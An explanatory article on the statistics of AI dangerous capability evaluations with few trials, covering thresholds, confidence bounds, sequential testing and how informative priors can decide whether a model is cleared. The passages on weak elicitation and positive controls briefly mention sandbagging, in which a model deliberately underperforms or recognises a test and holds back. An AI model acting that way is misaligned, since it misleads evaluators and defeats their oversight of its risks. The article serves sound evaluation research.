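# Informative priors in dangerous capability evaluations with few trials

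## What do dangerous capability evaluations decide, and how many trials do they run?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, a task that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company network or producing a virus. AI developers and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a new model's release. Realistic tests are slow and expensive, so testers often run only five or ten trials, too few to estimate the model's long-run success rate precisely. Statisticians can supplement the results with a prior, a probability distribution over the success rate that is chosen before seeing any results. A prior is informative if it favours some success rates over others based on expert judgement or earlier data. With so few trials, the prior can determine whether the developer treats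 the model as dangerous.

### From a capability level to a release decision

Developers write the rules for these decisions into safety frameworks, which are public policies that describe levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level calls for. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

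Nobody can directly measure whether a model has reached a new capability level. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the company instead runs proxy tests and decides in advance which scores will suggest that a model has reached one. Staff then weigh the scores alongside other evidence, such as red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw harmful work out of the model), and reach what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

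OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes four sets of questions about laboratory work that serve as proxies for High capability in biology, meaning the ability to give novices meaningful help with known threats. One set has 322 virology questions. The 36 virologists who tried them averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that score to 31%, took it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the threshold. Astra scored about 56% on this set. It exceeded the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treats it as High.

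One of those three results depended on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, partly because it refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%.

Sometimes there is no expert score to use as a threshold. In one proxy task for the Critical level in biology, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI acknowledges that a threshold for this task is difficult to set. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, it chose 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40.

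Two developers can also set different thresholds for the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets the threshold for the virology questions at the average expert score, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, which is above both, but a model that scored 27% would have reached only Anthropic's threshold.

A score above the threshold does not decide the outcome either. Anthropic's higher biological level, CB-2, covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Mythos 5.1 beat a benchmark on both of the automated tests Anthropic runs for this level. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, because experts who worked with it found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. But it kept the expanded safeguards it had chosen for the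 previous model.

The developer makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The group can also ask for more testing, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk a model adds to what already exists, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve the risk report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

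OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In response, the company encrypted the stored copies of the model, isolated them more strictly and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools. OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

### Published trial counts

A trial is one attempt at a task, by a model or by a person using it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives some of the clearest published counts, for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI gave the model small hacking exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and averaged its results over five runs. AISI also used larger simulations, including "The Last Ones", a corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32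 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average.

The model never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it is bad at attacking such equipment. A model may fail a trial for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested.

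AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The increase from the earlier checkpoint's three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two batches of ten trials from one unchanged model with a 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

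Developers' own tests have counts of the same order:

| Test | Tester | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Small hacking exercises | AISI | 5 per exercise |
| The Last Ones | AISI | 10 |
| Cooling Tower (newer checkpoint) | AISI | 10 |
| Turning 41 known browser-engine flaws into attacks | OpenAI | 5 per flaw |
| Reverse engineering 262 program files | OpenAI | 4 per file |
| Designing RNA sequences | Anthropic | 8 |
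| Biologists planning a defence against a crop disease, with the model's help | Anthropic | 5 teams |

Tests with many tasks can estimate an average closely even with few trials per task. Four trials on each of 262 files make more than a thousand trials, although the files come from only 19 original programs, so the results are not fully independent. Trials are scarcest in the tests that most resemble the real threat, which use one large network or a few teams of biologists working for 16 hours.

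The number of trials also matters more when a model fails than when it succeeds. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a browser and on the core of an operating system, and it built a working attack on each. One such success proves that the model can do the task at all, but after a failure, the next attempt might still have worked. Small trial counts are therefore the biggest problem when a developer wants to conclude that a model's success rate is below the threshold.

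### Why a threshold depends on retries

Developers often report whether a model succeeded at least once in k attempts, a measure commonly called pass@k. On the reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reported both pass@1 and pass@4. With four attempts at each file, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%.

The success rate p is the long-run share of trials that would succeed under the test conditions. If k attempts are independent and have the same p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% success rate has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

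| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 | in 10 | in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A 10% threshold is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states whether it applies to each attempt or to a series of attempts. If an attacker can try 30 times, a model that falls below a threshold of 10% per attempt could still give that attacker up to a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit that chance to 50%, the developer would need a threshold of about 2.3% per attempt, and ten trials have almost no power to distinguish a 2.3% success rate from a 10% one.

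The same model can score very differently depending on the measure. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on ten long hacking challenges, and OpenAI reported both how many challenges each model solved at least once and its average success rate. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six of the ten (60%) at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. Astra solved nine (90%), with an average of 59%.

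The formula can exaggerate what retries achieve. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, for an average of 5%. With thirty attempts at each task, it would solve about 48% of them, not the 79% that the formula gives for a 5% success rate, because retries don't help with tasks the model cannot do. A real attacker may also get fewer attempts than a tester. AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a clumsy first attempt might alert the defenders and prevent another.

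### Two kinds of elicitation

The words "under the test conditions" matter because p depends on capability elicitation as well as on the model. Capability elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. In one of its task sets, AISI capped the amount of text that a model could process on each task at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated networks when it reached their much larger limit of 100 million tokens.

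Testers do not always elicit a model's full capabilities. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of capability elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If elicitation is weak, running more trials under the same conditions only gives a more precise estimate of a success rate that is too low.

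Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning experts' beliefs into probabilities, which can serve as a prior. For example, virologists might be asked how likely it is that a model's success rate is above 10%. This is different from eliciting a model's capabilities, but the two can interact. An expert who assumes that the testers will use strong tools should expect a higher success rate than one who assumes a bare model.

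### Ten failures and a prior

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs ten trials of a simulated network attack, and the model fails all ten. The developer considers the capability present if the model's success rate is above a threshold, t, of 10%. This figure has some precedent in Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), which gives 10% as an example of a success rate for identifying the hardest level of task a model can handle.

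A developer may have to decide whether to clear a model that failed all ten trials. The observed success rate is zero, but a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time. The usual confidence bounds, which use no prior, extend well above 10%.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such results with a prior. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the success rate can only be 2%, which is below the threshold, or 20%, which is above it. (A realistic prior would cover every rate from 0 to 100%.) The prior is the evaluator's belief before the test, in this case that the two rates are equally likely.

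The likelihood is the probability of the observed results under each possible success rate. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of failing ten trials in a row, compared with about 11% (0.8^10) for a model that succeeds 20% of the time.

Among 1,000 models that match the evaluator's prior, 500 would be of each kind. About 409 of the weaker models would fail all ten trials, and so would about 54 of the stronger ones. Roughly 12% of the 463 models with ten failures are therefore of the stronger kind. After ten failures, the evaluator's probability that the success rate is 20% falls from 50% to 12%. This updated belief is called the posterior. If one of the ten trials had succeeded, that probability would have been 62%, so the result of a single trial can change the posterior substantially.

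The exceedance probability is the probability, given the results, that the success rate is above the threshold. A developer who uses it needs a cut-off below which it will clear the model. For example, a developer with a cut-off of 5% would not clear a model whose exceedance probability is 12%.

Suppose a colleague had looked at last year's models before the test and put the probability of a 20% success rate at only 10%. The imagined thousand models would then contain 900 weaker ones and 100 stronger ones. About 735 of the weaker models and 11 of the stronger ones would fail all ten trials, which gives an exceedance probability of 1.4%, so the colleague would clear the model on the same ten failures.

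## What can a handful of trials show without an informative prior?

The two evaluators in the last example saw the same ten failures and disagreed only because they began with different priors. Evaluators can also analyse the failures without an informative prior, using confidence bounds and likelihood ratios.

### Bounds after a run of failures

If trials are independent, a model with success rate p fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the success rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 25.9% for ten trials. A model with a higher success rate would fail all ten less than 5% of the time, so testers who see ten failures can rule out those rates at the usual 95% confidence level. They cannot rule out 15% or 20%, which are both well above the hypothetical developer's 10% threshold.

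| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

To rule out a 10% success rate, the developer needs 29 trials without a success. To rule out the stricter threshold of about 2.3%, at which an attacker with 30 attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, the developer needs about 130. For larger numbers of trials, the upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

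The 95% describes how often the method works. If testers used it many times, the bound would fall below the true success rate at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model's success rate is below 25.9%, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

### Intervals when some trials succeed

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes in 10 attempts, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of three or fewer.

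Many evaluators use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the observed success rate, s, where the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). With one success in ten trials, this gives an interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative values. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, even though ten failures don't rule out a higher success rate.

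Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

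Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide and recommend either the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a default prior. However, their main simulation draws success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which favours that method. The wider interval can also be worth using when a developer wants to clear a model. After ten failures in ten trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is about 21%, yet a model with a 22% success rate would fail all ten trials about 8% of the time. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound falls below the true success rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is.

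### How much ten failures should change someone's mind

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same result is under two success rates. The model in the earlier example, with a 20% success rate, has a 10.7% chance of failing all ten trials, while a model with a 5% success rate has a 59.9% chance. The ratio is 0.18, so the weaker model is about 5.6 times as likely to fail all ten.

By Bayes' rule, evaluators multiply their odds by this ratio, whatever their prior. If only these two rates are possible, an evaluator who gave the 20% rate a 50% probability would lower that probability to 15%. One who started at 90% would end at 62%, and one who started at 10% would end at 2%. They still disagree about the model, but they can agree on the factor by which the trials should change their odds.

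Each failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate against the lower by 0.84, and each success multiplies them by 4, so one success cancels about eight failures. Nine failures and one success together multiply the odds by 0.85, which hardly favours either rate.

The ratio also depends on which rates the evaluator compares. For 12% against 8%, ten failures give a ratio of 0.64, which only weakly favors the lower rate. A developer usually wants to compare all the rates above the threshold with all the rates below it. That requires deciding how much weight to give each rate, and those weights are a prior.

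### Testing for the absence of a capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the decision to clear a model as a one-sided test. The tester assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects this assumption only if a model at the threshold would rarely do as badly as the tested model. With a 5% error limit and a 10% threshold, the test again requires 29 failures with no successes.

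A test also needs power, meaning a good chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. The 29-trial test has little power because it clears a model only if every trial fails. That would happen 56% of the time for a model with a 2% success rate, and 23% of the time for one with a 5% success rate. A test planned with 46 trials and one allowed success would clear the model with the 2% rate 77% of the time. A ten-trial test has zero power, because even ten failures are not enough to clear a model.

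Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Ten trials cannot support a claim of absence at 95% confidence for any threshold below 25.9%.

The paper also covers developers who test several capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten capabilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement for each capability from 29 straight failures to 51. The Simes correction is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

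Whether a developer needs a correction depends on the decision. If it will release a model only when all ten tests clear it, a model with even one capability above the threshold still has at most a 5% chance of being released, so no correction is necessary. If it decides separately for each capability whether to drop the safeguards, each test adds another chance of dropping them by mistake.

### Stopping early

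Testers need to choose their stopping rule in advance, even though they would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose a tester plans 29 trials, sees one success and then adds 17 more in the hope of meeting the 46-trial standard. Either standard alone would wrongly clear a model with a 10% success rate just under 5% of the time, but trying both gives the model two chances to pass and raises the error rate to about 7%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, warns that the usual guarantees fail for a team that "watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good".

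The sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem. After every trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio between a dangerous rate and an acceptable one. The tester stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits, set beforehand from the error rates they will accept. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

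For example, a tester might treat a 10% success rate as dangerous and a 2% rate as acceptable. The tester accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model with a 10% rate and a 10% chance of failing to clear one with a 2% rate. The smallest fixed-length test that meets both limits has 76 trials and clears a model with at most three successes. A sequential test would clear a model after 34 failures in a row, and each success would add about 20 trials. The sequential test would need about 50 trials on average for a model with a 2% success rate.

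Sequential testing doesn't make ten trials enough, though. A model with a 10% success rate fails all of its first 28 trials more than 5% of the time, so any rule that clears models after 28 or fewer straight failures breaks the 5% limit.

AISI has released optstop, a tool described in its *Optimal stopping* that ends testing early when an estimate is precise or stable enough. That is a different goal from deciding which side of a threshold a model is on. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten repeats of each, without changing the overall conclusions. A test with ten attempts at one network has far fewer trials to cut.

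### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Before testing, a developer can work out how much a clean result, meaning one with no successes, could prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this limit an "evidential ceiling". It is the largest factor by which one result could change the odds that a model is dangerous, given the number of trials the tester can run.

Kaur compares a dangerous rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio for n trials without a success is

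Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged. With p at 10% and r at one half, the comparison is between 10% and 5%, and ten failures give a ratio of 0.58, which reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by about 42%.

A tester needs roughly −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) trials to multiply the odds by a target factor τ or less. The table gives the exact numbers for three pairs of rates. Kaur calculated the last two columns, and the first uses the same formula with a 10% threshold.

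| Effect on the odds | 10% against 5% | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 13 trials | 138 | 1,386 |
| Cut to a tenth | 43 trials | 458 | 4,602 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 86 trials | 915 | 9,204 |

If the tester can run at most N trials, the same formula gives a boundary, p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). When the dangerous rate is below this boundary, even a clean result falls short of the target. With 100,000 trials, r at one half and a target of halving the odds, the boundary is about 0.0014%. With ten trials it is about 13%, which is already above a 10% threshold.

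The likelihood ratio can be calculated without a prior, but whether it is small enough depends on the prior and the stakes. Kaur sets the threshold τ at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one, and O is the prior odds that the model is dangerous. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the ratio must fall to 1/100, which takes 86 failures when comparing a 10% success rate with a 5% one. Only 45 failures are needed if the prior odds are 1 to 9.

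Kaur also argues that a result with no successes can be stronger evidence than a single success. In ten trials, exactly one success raises the odds that the model's success rate is 10% rather than 5% by a factor of 1.2, while ten failures lower them by a factor of 1.7. One success proves that the model can do the task, but it does little to rule out a 5% success rate, because a model with that rate often succeeds once in ten attempts.

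Tests that separate dangerous from acceptable models more sharply need fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team can get a dangerous model to succeed 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10%. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With rates of 20% and 5%, the same change would take 13 failures. A task that almost any model can complete doesn't distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones, even if dangerous models nearly always succeed at it.

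### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Kaur warns that testers can easily inflate the count. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous answer, the whole exchange is one trial. A second trial would start from the beginning, with a different operator and nothing carried over.

Repeated runs of one task may be independent and still all be affected by that task's peculiarities. Suppose a model's attempts to break in succeed 20% of the time on half of all company networks and never on the other half, for an average of 10%. If testers build 29 different networks at random and run the model once on each, it fails every trial about 5% of the time. If they build one network and run the model on it 29 times, it fails every trial about 50% of the time, because half of the possible networks are ones it can never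 break into. More runs on that network would hardly lower that chance.

Repeating a task is still useful because its outcome can vary between runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested when AI agents would cause irreversible damage in simulated business software, starting each run with a fresh database. The most capable model caused damage on only one of 20 tasks, in 5 of that task's 32 runs. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and ten runs have about an 18% chance.

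Both kinds of variation matter in practice. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the report, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more between questions. On logic problems, they were less consistent on any one question but varied less between questions. Extra runs per question are therefore more useful for the logic problems, and extra questions are more useful for the table problems.

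Statisticians often correct for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials within a cluster. With ten attempts at each of three tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 30 trials carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Khurdi found a similar correlation, 0.21, for damage across 100 combinations of model and task. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the clusters statistically when they matter.

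Published results don't always contain enough detail to make the correction. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of the prompts. As Kaur points out, readers can calculate the rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

Even a large and varied set of tasks supports conclusions only about tasks like those in the set. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski found that a finite test can sometimes support a guarantee about average performance across a family of environments. They also proved that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs is not enough, in general, to support a guarantee that holds in every case. A developer might therefore estimate how often a model breaks into networks like the test networks, but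 cannot use the same trials to show that there is no network the model could break into.

### When the test itself is too weak

Confidence bounds apply to the success rate under the test conditions, and weak capability elicitation lowers that rate. A capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

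For example, a token cap lowered GPT-5.5's results on AISI's longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that such caps also affect how fast AI agents' capabilities seem to grow. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, the study covered seven benchmarks, and success rates rose by up to 25 percent with more computing power.

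Testers could allow for the gap if they knew its size, but they rarely do. For example, if an attacker's better tools would double a model's success rate, testers would need to rule out a 5% success rate in their own test to rule out 10% for the attacker. That takes 59 failures in a row instead of 29.

For this reason, a developer that wants to argue that a model lacks a capability needs evidence about the quality of its tests as well as the results. In its 2024 template for such arguments, AISI calls for evidence that the testers guarded against weak elicitation and against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI adds that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the threshold.

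Kaur proposes checking a test with a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability. If the reference model succeeds in nine of ten runs, the test can detect the capability, and ten failures by a new model are evidence that the new model lacks it. If the reference model succeeds only once, those ten failures are weak evidence. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often they succeed. The control can still mislead, because a new model that has the capability may recognise the test and hold back.

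## How much can the choice of prior change the verdict?

Even when a positive control has shown that a test works, ten failures are still consistent with success rates as high as 25.9%. A developer who wants to clear the model on those failures needs further evidence or belief, which a Bayesian analysis represents in the prior. The earlier example allowed only two success rates. If the prior instead covers every rate from 0 to 100%, the developer can calculate exactly how much the verdict depends on the choice of prior.

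### The Beta prior and the clearing rule

Statisticians usually describe beliefs about a success rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its density at success rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Increasing a shifts the distribution towards higher success rates, and increasing b shifts it towards lower ones. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which every success rate is equally likely.

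The likelihood of k successes in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the Beta(a, b) prior by this likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

In the examples below, the developer clears a model if the exceedance probability is below a cut-off of 5%. The 5% is a convention, since the right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to Bayesian evaluation from AISI, explains why a developer would want such a rule. If the threshold is 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and a score of 25.1% risky, and a developer can't settle such close calls from the scores alone.

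The exceedance probability has a simple formula when a = 1 and every trial fails. The posterior is then Beta(1, b + n), and the area of its density above the threshold t is

(1 − t)^(b + n).

For other whole numbers a and b, the exceedance probability equals the chance of getting at most a + k − 1 successes in a + b + n − 1 trials with success rate t. A spreadsheet can calculate it for any Beta distribution.

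### Ten failures under three priors

In the hypothetical example, the model fails all ten trials and the threshold is 10%. An evaluator with a uniform prior gets an exceedance probability of 0.9^11, or 31%. An evaluator with a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 10%, gets 13.5%. An evaluator with a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%, gets 4.7% and is the only one of the three to clear the model.

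Beta(1, 19) is not an absurdly optimistic prior, since it gives a 13.5% probability, before any testing, that the success rate is above the threshold. The second evaluator starts from Beta(1, 9) and reaches Beta(1, 19) only after observing ten failures in the test. Choosing Beta(1, 19) as the prior therefore has the same effect as adding ten unobserved failures to the second evaluator's prior.

The choice of prior matters here because the threshold is low for so few trials. If the threshold were 25%, the evaluator with the uniform prior would calculate a probability of 0.75^11, or 4.2%, that the model's success rate exceeds it, and all three evaluators would clear the model.

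### The tipping point

In the formula (1 − t)^(b + n), b and n have the same effect, so each unit of b counts as one imagined failure. For a 10% threshold, the exceedance probability drops below 5% once b + n reaches 29, and the developer can reach that total with any mixture of real and imagined failures.

| Real failures | Smallest whole b that clears the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 5 | 24 |
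| 10 | 19 |
| 20 | 9 |
| 28 | 1 (the uniform prior) |

With ten real failures, the tipping point is b = 19 (18.4 before rounding up), the weakest Beta(1, b) prior that reverses the verdict. With b = 29 or higher, the developer would clear the model without running any trials.

The exact test uses no prior, which corresponds to b = 0, and requires 29 real failures. Bowyer and colleagues similarly describe the exact interval as equivalent to the Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. Compared with the exact test, a developer needs one fewer trial under the uniform prior and 19 fewer under Beta(1, 19).

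The imagined failures that a prior adds to the data do not make the test better at catching a dangerous model. A developer who uses a Beta(1, 19) prior with ten trials will still clear a model 35% of the time if its true success rate is exactly at the 10% threshold.

The tipping point lets readers judge a verdict without agreeing on a prior, because they only have to decide whether they would accept a prior as strong as the verdict requires. Statisticians call this approach reverse-Bayes. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes a version called the Analysis of Credibility, which finds the prior needed to make a result convincing or unconvincing.

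*Prior distributions*, a chapter in the statistics textbook *The BUGS Book*, applies the idea to a trial of the drug anistreplase in heart attack patients. Of the 163 patients who received the drug, 13 died, compared with 23 of the 148 who received a placebo. With a vague prior, the drug appears to save lives. The chapter then calculates the widest prior centred on "no effect" that would make this finding inconclusive. That prior's 95% interval runs from an 84% cut in the odds of death to a sixfold increase. Few doctors would expect effects that large, so even a mildly sceptical prior would make the finding inconclusive.

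A developer could report a clearance in the same way, by stating that the model failed ten times and that the verdict depends on adding at least 19 imagined failures. A reader with good evidence that similar models nearly always fail might accept this, but one who thinks the new model could be quite different from older ones probably would not.

### One success in ten

With one success and nine failures, the exceedance probability is 70% under the uniform prior and 20% under Beta(1, 19). The evaluator using Beta(1, 19) would have cleared the model after ten failures, but the single success prevents this. That evaluator would need another 17 trials without a success to clear the model.

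The table gives the exceedance probability for a 10% threshold under seven priors. The Jeffreys prior is another common default, a prior intended to carry little information.

| Prior | Mean | Before testing | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 67% | 99% | 66% | 89% | 99.6% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 90% | 31% | 70% | 98% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 80% | 14% | 56% | 97% |
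| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 39% | 13.5% | 42% | 89% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 13.5% | 4.7%, clear | 20% | 67% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 16% | 4.4%, clear | 27% | 81% |
| Beta(1, 29) | 3.3% | 4.7%, clear | 1.6%, clear | 8.8% | 44% |

Under any of these priors, a single success is enough to keep a model from being cleared. Within the Beta(1, b) family, clearing a model after one success in ten trials takes b = 36, which is well above the value that would clear it with no trials. So if a developer's prior from this family left any reason to run the test, that prior cannot justify clearing the model after a success.

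Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times on AISI's simulated corporate network. With three successes, most of the priors give a probability of two-thirds or more that the success rate exceeds 10%. The choice of prior changes the verdict only when every trial fails, which is also when a developer is most likely to want to clear the model.

### How many trials a prior is worth

*Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) describes a prior's strength as the number of observations that would carry the same information. For a Beta(a, b) prior, this effective sample size is a + b, so Beta(1, 19) is worth 20 trials. The paper gives an example close to the ten-trial test, in which a prior worth one observation is reasonable with ten observations, but a prior worth 20 dominates the result.

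With a Beta(a, b) prior and n trials, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success rate, and the prior's share of the weight is (a + b)/(a + b + n). With ten trials, Beta(1, 19) has two-thirds of the weight, while the uniform prior, which is equivalent to two trials, has one-sixth.

The BUGS Book explains that the number of imagined trials in a prior depends on the prior that the evaluator imagines starting from. Beta(1, 19) amounts to one success in 20 trials if the evaluator starts from Beta(0, 0), which contains no trials, but to no successes in 18 trials if the evaluator starts from the uniform prior. The second description makes the same prior sound more favourable to the developer.

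For priors that are not Beta distributions, Morita and colleagues start with a nearly empty prior, update it with m imagined observations, and find the m at which the updated distribution is about as sharply curved as the real prior. They suggest showing m to the experts whose judgement went into the prior. In a planned cancer trial of two drugs combined, the priors for the separate drugs were worth about 547 and 757 patients. That was appropriate because doctors had a lot of experience with each drug, but an expert whose opinion came from trials with around 100 patients should have revised it. Similarly, an evaluator who has only seen a related model fail five times should hesitate over a prior worth 20 trials.

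Effective sample size can be misleading when there are no successes. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(0.5, 9.5) are both worth ten trials, but after ten failures the first gives an exceedance probability of 13.5% and the second gives 4.4%. Lowering a from 1 to 0.5 moves much of the prior's probability very close to zero, where ten failures don't remove it. With a fixed at 0.5, the tipping point is b = 8.5, so a prior worth nine trials can reverse the verdict, compared with 20 when a = 1. A rule limiting a prior's weight would also have to account for its shape.

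*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example with an even smaller *a*. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk. The paper's informative prior has a mean equal to the old dye's risk and gives a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is less than five times as high. This prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. Although there are six times as many real patients, the prior lowers the 95% upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11%.

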